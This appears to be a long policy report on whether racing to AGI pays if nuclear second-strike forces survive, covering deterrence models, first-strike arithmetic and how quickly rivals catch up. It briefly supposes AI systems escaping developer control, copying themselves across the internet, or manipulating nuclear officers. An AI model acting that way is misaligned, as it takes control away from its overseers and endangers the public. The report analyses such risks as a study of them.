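# The case for racing to AGI if nuclear deterrence survives

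## The argument for racing and what it assumes about nuclear weapons

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. It might follow AGI quickly, since AI systems could speed up the design of their successors. The United States and China are the main contenders to build both. Since 2024, a number of American officials, executives and writers have argued that the United States has to build them before China does. Some conclude that it should race, which means developing AI faster than it otherwise would, and accepting less safety work, to be first.

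The United States, China and Russia can destroy one another's cities with nuclear weapons. The best-known argument for racing to AGI assumes that the winner would escape that threat. If the winner would still be vulnerable, the argument needs to be revised, and it isn't obvious in advance how much of it would hold.

### The argument and its advocates

Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. AGI is coming, probably soon, and superintelligence may come soon after it.
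2. The first country to have it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to impose its will on every rival.
3. A rival's victory would be terrible.
4. Therefore one must be first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which includes a chapter titled *The Free World Must Prevail*. He uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model of decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided munitions and stealth. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a similar technological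 gap, because billions of automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

He also expects China to be a serious competitor, because he thinks it can make good enough chips, build power plants faster than the United States, and steal the key algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories. He fears that a dictator could use AGI to create an army and police force of obedient machines. These would never join a coup or a popular revolt, so the dictatorship might last forever.

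The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the conclusion into a policy proposal in November 2024. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which marks a project as a national priority. The list gives no argument for racing. It defines AGI unusually demandingly, as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. The definition matters because a system that could outperform every living weapons designer would give its first owners a very different advantage from one that could only do office work competently.

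By 2026 the argument had shrunk to a slogan. When a reporter asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, President Donald Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing the edge to China a national security threat. Nine days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", as Innocent (2026) reported in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*. (He meant AI in general. In the same speech he renamed the whole field "super intelligence".) Trump also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, in a passage that Borenstein (2026) quoted in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super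 intelligence'?*

Company leaders attach more conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that if progress continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In the same essay, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Anthropic itself says democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who oppose racing, quote similar statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, including a call by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical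 rivals".

### Why a decisive advantage has to defeat nuclear retaliation

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. The jump in capability would have to be very fast, since rivals who see gradual gains can build their own systems and keep rough parity. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrents, because a country that can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation can still refuse a demand. They give the example of an all-out war with China, which the United States might eventually win but would not risk because it could lose a major city.

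Although Katzke and Futerman think racing is a mistake, Aschenbrenner agrees with them on the nuclear condition. He believes superintelligence would meet it. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

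The historical evidence he offers is weaker than the scenario. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War shows how a technological lead works against an enemy that cannot strike back at the winner's cities. His other example is an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. That is a great success against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the remaining 1 percent would have meant about three nuclear explosions.

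*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state project power widely while nuclear deterrence stays intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the winner's mercy. The race argument's premise of decisive advantage requires a strategic monopoly.

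### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries get it by hiding weapons, moving them around, armouring them, and keeping several kinds so that no single failure removes that ability.

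Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay submerged for months, in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so hunters have to listen for very quiet submarines against background noise. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which move often and hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. The United States has bombers and keeps land-based missiles in hardened silos. The command networks that carry a leader's order to the crews also have to survive an attack well enough to work.

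An attacker could try to escape nuclear retaliation by destroying the rival's nuclear forces in a disarming first strike, cutting its command networks, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever it fires back. Each approach has to work almost perfectly. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and Winter-Levy judges that one escaped submarine is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

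Some invented numbers show how hard it is to destroy every launcher. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.99 percent against each launcher. This calculation depends on the assumption of independence. A single breakthrough that exposed every launcher at once would make the successes come together, and people who doubt that deterrence will last have that kind of event in mind. Even then, someone would have to trust the breakthrough, which nobody could fully test without starting the war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

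Two rivals are in a state of mutual nuclear vulnerability when each has a second-strike capability that the other cannot neutralize, as the United States and Russia do now. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that matter enough to Russia.

### Supposing that deterrence survives

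Suppose that mutual nuclear vulnerability outlasts AGI, so that the United States, China and Russia can each still destroy the others' cities after being attacked, whatever any of them achieves with AI. This assumption is contestable. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, but others are much less sure. This report discusses the assumption's probability later, because some people cite the chance that deterrence fails as a reason to race.

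If nuclear deterrence survives, cyberattacks, proxy wars, enormous differences in wealth and subnuclear dominance all remain possible, but none of the three countries can disarm another and then dictate terms. The argument for racing therefore can't assume that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, only that it gains some advantage, of a size still to be settled. Without further argument, this weaker premise doesn't show that a country must be first.

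Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with AGI would conquer other countries and make its rule permanent at home. If nuclear deterrence survives, conquest is much less likely where the target has its own nuclear weapons, but the dictatorship could still make its rule permanent. Reaching AGI first doesn't by itself prevent that either. If China reaches AGI two years after the United States, its government still gets an obedient police force. Aschenbrenner's remedy is to bargain from overwhelming strength. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would promise China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. China would have less reason to accept this deal if its nuclear deterrent still worked.

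His case against a treaty depends on the same premise. He calls an international safety agreement "fanciful" because a lead of a few months might be decisive, which would make the temptation to cheat overwhelming. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which he thinks was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much from a crash programme. If second-strike forces survive AGI, an agreement on AI would look more like those nuclear agreements.

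The assumption that nuclear deterrence survives also weakens an argument against racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state which expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the AGI project was finished. That reason largely disappears if the state knows its deterrent is safe. But a state may wrongly believe its deterrent is at risk, and that fear can also start a war.

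### Building, building first and building fast

Public debate about AGI tends to conflate whether to build it at all, whether to build it first, and how fast to go, though these questions can have different answers. Better medicine and higher productivity are reasons to build AGI, but a country could enjoy much of both even if another country built it first. Katzke and Futerman point out that with AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, whether or not it led in developing it.

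A country or developer can slow down and still be first if its lead over the next one is long enough. If nothing else changes, a country two years ahead that stops for six months to work on safety is still eighteen months ahead, while a country two months ahead that does the same ends up four months behind. Aschenbrenner stresses the need for a long lead, partly so that the United States can "cash in" some of it for safety at the critical moment. This is an argument for being first and then slowing down. A country can also stay ahead without speeding up by holding its rival back, through controls on chip exports or better security at its own laboratories.

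In September, a reporter asked Trump about the pace of AI development and he answered about who was ahead, which shows how easily the two questions are confused. Trump also told the UN that the United States led China "by a lot". The larger that lead is, the less a pause would endanger it. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, but AsiaOne reported that he also called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Those positions are consistent if the lead is long enough or the rival slows down too.

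### The value of being first against the risk that speed adds

Racing is a decision to buy a better chance of being first and to pay for it in risk. Call the prize $W$: how much better off a country is for arriving first than for arriving second. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which going faster raises its chance of arriving first. On the other side, let $\Delta r$ be the amount by which going faster raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Let $L$ be what the country would lose in one. Then racing pays, roughly, when

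$$\Delta p \cdot W > \Delta r \cdot L$$

(The exact version shrinks the left side slightly, because nobody collects the prize after a catastrophe.)

Suppose, using made-up figures, that racing raises a country's chance of being first from 60 to 80 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 7 percent. Racing is then worthwhile if the prize for being first, $W$, is more than about a tenth of $L$, the loss from a catastrophe. People disagree about how large $W$ is relative to $L$. Someone who believes that second place means subjugation will put $W$ close to $L$ and can easily justify racing even at a considerably higher risk. But if a person expects second place to mean a few years of slower growth and an uncomfortable dependence on foreign software, they may put $W$ at a fiftieth of $L$, which is far too little to justify two percentage points of added risk.

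Mutual nuclear vulnerability mainly lowers $W$, because it removes the outcome in which the loser is at the winner's mercy. It has little effect on $\Delta r$, since a hurried developer can lose control of an AI system whether or not nuclear deterrence survives. If the rival speeds up in response, $\Delta p$ can fall to almost zero while both countries still take the extra risk.

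## What a leader in AGI can still gain from a nuclear-armed rival

James Fearon examines what a country could gain from AGI if its rivals kept their nuclear deterrents. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", is in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Fearon uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's models to superintelligence, because people have predicted that systems across that whole range will cause a military revolution. He concludes that AGI would not much improve a country's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state, or to coerce that state over anything it considers vital.

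### From a wrestling match to an auction

Fearon starts from an argument by Thomas Schelling, the Cold War theorist of deterrence, that nuclear weapons changed international politics by letting a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size and quality of its forces, and in the long run on its population and economy. A country with a second-strike capability can be behind on all of these and still make an invasion ruinous for the invader.

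Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's, and a far smaller economy than any of them. Without nuclear weapons, such a country would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With them, Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make Kim Jong Un stop his weapons programme. Wealth hasn't helped much either, even though the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over the North, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours.

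North Korea has other protection besides its nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that Seoul is close enough to the border for the North to devastate it with conventional missiles, and China has been the North's treaty ally since 1961. Nobody invaded in the decades before the first North Korean nuclear test in 2006. Still, adversaries with an enormous lead in wealth and technology have gotten very little obedience from a government that fears for its survival, and AGI would mostly add to leads of that kind.

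Fearon compares a conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger wrestler can throw the weaker one even if he cares less about the outcome. With nuclear weapons, the conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can always raise its bid, so which side cares more matters at least as much as which side is stronger.

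A simple model (not Fearon's own) makes this more precise. Let $v$ be what a state would gain by getting its way in a dispute, and $c$ what it would lose in a nuclear war. If it concedes, it gets nothing. If it stands firm, it gets $v$ unless war breaks out, which happens with probability $p$. It should then stand firm as long as

$$p < \frac{v}{v+c}$$

Suppose the attacker considers nuclear war 100 times as bad as achieving its goal would be good. It will accept about a 1 percent risk of war. The defender stands to lose its capital and its government, and considers nuclear war only twice as bad as losing them, so it will accept a risk of up to 33 percent. The attacker therefore backs down first. AGI could multiply the attacker's economy and army without changing how much risk either side will accept. The model assumes that each side knows the other's limit, but real governments misjudge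 these limits, which is one reason the risk of nuclear war persists. Fearon expects that risk to be greatest where states care intensely about what is at stake, as over Taiwan or Kashmir.

If nuclear deterrence survives, a leader in AGI can't expect to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, replace its government or dictate to it on vital matters. The same is true of the second country to reach AGI, so these aims give neither country a reason to hurry.

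### A strike that works 95 percent of the time

AGI could change the result of the auction by lowering $c$, the damage that the leader would suffer in a nuclear war. The most direct way is to destroy most of the rival's weapons first. In July 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated that China had about 620 warheads. Suppose that AGI lets the United States launch a strike that destroys 95 percent of them. That would be an astonishing military success, and it would leave

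$$620 \times 0.05 = 31$$

warheads. If half of those never reach a target, because missiles fail or defences stop them or the order doesn't get through, about 15 still do. To bring the expected number of survivors below one, the strike would have to destroy more than 99.8 percent. Russia has roughly seven times as many warheads as China, so a 95 percent strike would leave it with over 200.

China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026. A surprise attack in peacetime might therefore leave China with very few weapons ready to fire. But an American president would have the least reason to attack in peacetime, and in a serious crisis China would presumably mount its warheads on missiles.

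China can also build more warheads. The Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030, and a strike would then have to destroy 97 percent of 1,000 to leave about as many as a strike that destroyed 95 percent would leave now. Chinese leaders have sized their nuclear force since the 1960s based on who they thought their main adversary was, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Semafor reported that Tong Zhao, another specialist, thinks the present buildup came largely from a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. On either account, China would probably enlarge its arsenal if an American lead seemed to threaten its deterrent.

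Strategists disagree about how much it matters to get from 620 warheads down to 31, and Winter-Levy describes two camps. Most academics think disarming a rival is pointless unless it is nearly complete, because even a tenth of the Chinese or Russian arsenal would devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, whose view has long been American policy, argues that losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty, and that even a partial ability to disarm the enemy makes American threats more credible.

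The auction model suggests that both camps have a point. If a strike would cut the attacker's expected loss to a tenth of what it was, the attacker would accept a risk of about 9 percent, up from about 1 percent. It would still back down well before a defender willing to accept 33 percent, but it would now outlast a rival willing to accept no more than 5 percent. Such a large but imperfect advantage could win disputes over matters the rival considers secondary, but it wouldn't win one over the survival of the rival's government.

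### Whether a leader would take the gamble

A president who had the option of a disarming first strike would still have to decide to use it. Winter-Levy points out that this means firing hundreds, potentially thousands, of nuclear weapons at another state. If the strike falls short, the attacker loses cities, and everyone knows roughly what that would look like. Life after a rival reaches AGI first is much harder to picture, and might not be so bad, so the president is likely to give more weight to the danger of a failed strike. Armed forces also take far longer to test a new system, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps than a laboratory takes to make the breakthrough.

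The United States has been in a somewhat similar position before. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor dictated terms to it. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike, and they did not want another war or want the world to see them as the aggressor. The monopoly did not even prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948.

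American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is only one case, and practical obstacles explain part of it. The United States had few bombs for most of that period, and the Soviet army could have retaliated against Western Europe. A leader who could disarm every rival would have fewer practical reasons to hold back than Harry Truman did, and might have fewer political reasons too if they did not answer to voters.

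### The objection that nobody can bound a superintelligence

All of this assumes that a superintelligence would be a much better version of things strategists already understand. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this assumption is justified. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them, who could reason carefully about strength and numbers but never think of a rifle.

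Fearon calls the resulting style of debate "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, someone proposes disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, and someone else replies that the AI will brainwash the officers who run them. If missile defence becomes perfect, a rival could smuggle bombs in the way traffickers smuggle drugs, unless the AI also detects all the smuggling. Fearon admits that he has no answer to some of these arguments.

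Fearon offers some limits on what AI could do. No AI will send anything faster than light. If a general picks a plan of attack by tossing coins in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. Nobody can gather enough information to predict next week's lottery numbers, or whether two countries will be at war in a few years. And turning a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working force still takes factories, budgets and training, so many people with conflicting interests have to change what they do. Fearon concedes that these limits are loose, and they still allow much that would frighten a nuclear planner.

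In his better reply, Fearon supposes that AI could do anything that physics allows. He argues that racing to get it would then make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it, and that the rational policy would be to stop such work everywhere, by force if necessary. The commentator Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks a related question: if AI becomes powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant, why assume that the United States would still control it? The gorilla comparison has the same implication, since gorillas would have no reason to race one another to create humans.

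An advocate of racing therefore has to believe that an AI could be strong enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent and still do what its owners want. This is possible, since software that found submarines in data the United States already collects would not need godlike powers, and a rival might not notice the breakthrough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open a dangerous window before the other side adapts. But someone who relies on that window is betting that nuclear deterrence will fail, at least for a time, and is no longer assuming that it survives.

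### What remains, and how much of it goes to the first

A leader in AGI could still gain disputed territory, power over countries without nuclear weapons, economic weight, and an advantage in intelligence and cyber operations, though only some of these gains depend on reaching AGI first.

Even a nuclear power will not risk its cities for every piece of land. Fearon thinks that early users of AGI on the battlefield may be able to seize or hold marginal territory that people value for nationalist reasons. He compares this with how drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. Taiwan is a harder case because both China and the United States care deeply about it. If China got AGI-assisted targeting first, it might use it to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an invasion. The United States could protect its conventional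 missiles much as it protects its nuclear ones, but this would take time.

Fearon guesses that AGI will favour the defender once both sides have it, because attackers will have to cross ground under increasingly accurate fire. So a country that wants to change a border has the most to gain from getting AGI first, while one that wants to keep the border where it is mainly needs to avoid falling far behind.

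Countries without nuclear weapons are more exposed, unless a nuclear-armed ally will take risks for them. Against these countries, an army equipped with AGI could hope for a one-sided victory like the US-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. This advantage requires only that the attacker has AGI and the target doesn't, so China could put heavy pressure on a non-nuclear neighbour even if it reached AGI two years after the United States. Being first matters more when great powers compete over the same country, because the leader might install bases or a friendly government there before its rival can respond.

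Economic growth could well be the largest gain, though it is also among the easiest for other countries to share. A richer country can equip its forces better, subsidise its exports and win friends with aid. Fearon accepts this, but denies that wealth would let it overrun a nuclear power. He thinks the most important military effect of AGI may be on arms production, where one country might become radically more efficient than the rest. To do so, it would have to settle political and organisational conflicts, which he thinks depends more on the quality of its society and government than on AGI. The first country to build AGI could therefore benefit from it later than a rival does.

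The first country to reach AGI would probably gain most in intelligence and cyber operations. If it alone could find every intruder in its own networks and shut down its enemy's communications and sensors, its conventional forces would have a great advantage, at least in the short run. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides can penetrate each other's systems, he expects commanders to lose confidence in any complicated operation, since they can't tell whether their equipment will work, and this might make them a little less willing to start a war. The one-sided advantage would therefore last only until the rival caught up. JPMorganChase's analysts see AI bringing finance, energy and telecommunications into the front line of interstate rivalry. The bank expects China to develop comparable technology, which would shift the competitive landscape again.

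### How AGI turns into power

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has published higher estimates of what is at stake. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) expects AI to transform the power politics of this century as nuclear weapons did those of the last. A later study, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and proposes five mechanisms by which it could shift power between the United States and China:

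- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or loss of control
- the political effects that follow from all this

Nuclear deterrence directly limits only the use of new military capabilities against a nuclear-armed rival. A leader in AGI could still become far more powerful in the rest of the world through economic growth and influence over information. But misalignment and political upheaval could weaken the leader, and they might well affect it first, since it would be the first to depend on AGI.

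Fearon concludes only that neither new weapons nor greater productivity "translates through military action to territorial or government control", which leaves other kinds of action open. A leader might combine propaganda, cyberattacks and trade restrictions in many small steps. None of them would be worth a nuclear war to the rival, but together they could leave it badly weakened. Deterrence theorists call these salami tactics. They are a serious problem for the argument that nuclear weapons would limit the value of an AGI lead, because hardly anyone would believe a threat to answer propaganda with a nuclear strike.

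The record so far supports Fearon's view. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of competition might "route around nuclear weapons", but he calls the results of past attempts to coerce nuclear-armed states with sanctions, information operations and cyber operations extremely mixed, and thinks even that is generous. Fearon expects AI propaganda to make people more sceptical and divided, and he finds it fanciful that it could make a huge majority believe whatever its owner wanted. A more divided rival might still benefit the leader, though. These judgements also draw on campaigns that people ran, and AGI could run far more at once and tailor each one. The most plausible way for a leader to make a very large gain seems to be slowly eroding a rival's independence without ever crossing the nuclear threshold.

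Even so, CNAS does not expect the first country with AGI to dominate automatically. The country would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which CNAS thinks could sometimes be unworkable. American experience partly supports this caution. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and against the Taliban, but lost both wars after long efforts to impose its political preferences.

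CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries pursue it, one comes close, only one has it, and both have it. The gains from being first come mostly while only one country has AGI. CNAS's advice treats this period as dangerous but survivable. It recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would make little sense if the second country could never catch up. If the period lasts a few months, the first country may have time to read some secrets and win a border dispute. Over a decade, it could rebuild its armed forces and bring much of the non-nuclear world under its influence.

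## How long a lead in AI lasts when rivals follow closely

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. If nuclear deterrence failed, a country could make even a short lead permanent by disarming its rival, or threatening to, and forbidding it to build AGI. If deterrence survives, the leader can't safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, so it has to let the rival keep working. It can impose sanctions or sabotage data centres, but the rival can rebuild the data centres. Sabotage big enough to stop the work for good would start to look like the kind of attack that nuclear weapons deter. The American nuclear monopoly ended in much this way in 1949. The value of being first therefore depends heavily on how soon the second country builds AGI.

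### The gap in 2026

Chinese models are close behind American ones on public tests. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had been 9 percent in May and had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. Meanwhile, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding, where a model does programming tasks by itself. By 9 October the gap was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, and the two figures may come from different methods, but both sources report that the gap is narrowing.

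A percentage gap doesn't convert directly into months, and it can shrink simply because the leader's scores are approaching the top of the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem with an index that combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. On this index the best score rose from 147.1 in April 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or slightly more than a point a month. Three percent of a score near 160 is about five points, so if Bloomberg's measure behaved like Epoch's, China would be between four and five months behind. That is a large assumption, and the estimate gives an order of magnitude at best.

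The gap between public models also leaves out what companies have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own record of its progress includes an internal model well ahead of anything it has released.

A lead also depends on the gap between closed models, which their makers offer only as a service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A country that has fallen behind can download the best open-weight model and build on it, so no country has to be further behind than that model.

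### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Even a sparse announcement helps, because a follower that knows a method works no longer has to wonder whether it is worth funding. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress showed no similar speedup until late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same advance arriving later at a second company. If so, OpenAI's head start on the most important idea of those years lasted little more than a year.

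A follower can also put huge numbers of questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The leader can close suspicious accounts, but it can't fully prevent this while it sells access to the public. Theft is even quicker, because a trained model is a file, and a spy who copies it gets the result of the whole programme at once. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Staff who change employers also take methods with them, though this probably narrows the gap between two companies in San Francisco more than the gap between San Francisco and Beijing.

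Even a follower that copies nothing needs less training compute (the number of calculations used in training) each year to match a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement falls about sixfold a year. It may fall faster for followers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the least compute used to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The upper estimates depend heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next model to match each of them therefore seemed to need unusually little compute.

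These rates imply a delay. If the leader trains with $k$ times the follower's compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the follower matches today's leading model after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years.

| Follower's compute | Delay at 6× a year | at 16× a year | at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the leader's | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
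| a hundredth of the leader's | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

The calculation favors the follower because it assumes that the follower gets every improvement in method immediately. On that assumption, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is only about a year behind.

### Chips, export controls and secrecy

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep Chinese developers short of compute. How well this works depends on how much compute good models need, and a December 2026 disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests they need less than outsiders thought. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer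 than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high.

By a rough calculation, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would take about a hundred days to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Export controls are unlikely to keep that many chips from a determined government. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum commenter backslashN (2026) calls the figure bad news for anyone hoping to slow the spread of AI by tracking compute. A reply in the thread points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, so the largest ones may well have used more.

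The final training run is only part of the cost, though. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money went to serving customers.

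Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how compute feeds research:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

A follower with equally good researchers but a tenth of the compute would improve its software only about 35 percent as fast ($10^{-0.45} \approx 0.35$). Export controls could therefore hurt a rival more by slowing its experiments than by blocking a big training run. The forecasts in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) include a similar link, so a shortage of compute also slows algorithmic progress.

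Some methods also work much better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A follower short of chips could copy such a method perfectly and gain little from it. Yet Chinese firms have narrowed the gap even though American firms had more Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg's analysts think the Chinese firms' leaner approach partly explains this. Export controls seem to slow followers by some months, perhaps more if they leave researchers short of chips for years.

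Secrecy also slows rivals, and companies have begun to use it in earnest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). When OpenAI published measurements of its own progress in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that doing so gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Secrecy protects a lead, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the leader's systems are safe, and it does little to stop spies.

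### Following on purpose

Some countries and companies may prefer to be fast followers, staying close behind the leader and copying what works. A follower skips the experiments that failed. If it waits a year, it needs perhaps a sixth of the training compute for the same result, and it can see which uses of the technology people will pay for. It may also learn from the leader's accidents. If the first country to let AI agents run its power grid suffers a week of blackouts, the second can keep its engineers in charge, or at least add the safeguard that the first lacked.

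Following closely behind the leader is a more reasonable strategy when each country remains vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, because the country that reaches AGI second still has its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A government could think AGI enormously important and still be content to reach it six months after a rival if it expected to get most of the benefits anyway.

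The strategy of learning from the leader's accidents fails if the leader hides them, as a company worried about its share price or a government worried about its prestige might. It also fails if the first serious accident spreads beyond the country that caused it. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and copied itself across the internet, the follower would learn nothing it could use in time. A follower only weeks behind also has little time to learn, because it will have trained a similar system before faults appear in the leader's.

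The follower also depends on the other country going first. If both countries try to follow, progress slows, which might suit them both. But the most serious problem for a follower would be a leader that starts to pull away.

### If AI speeds up AI research

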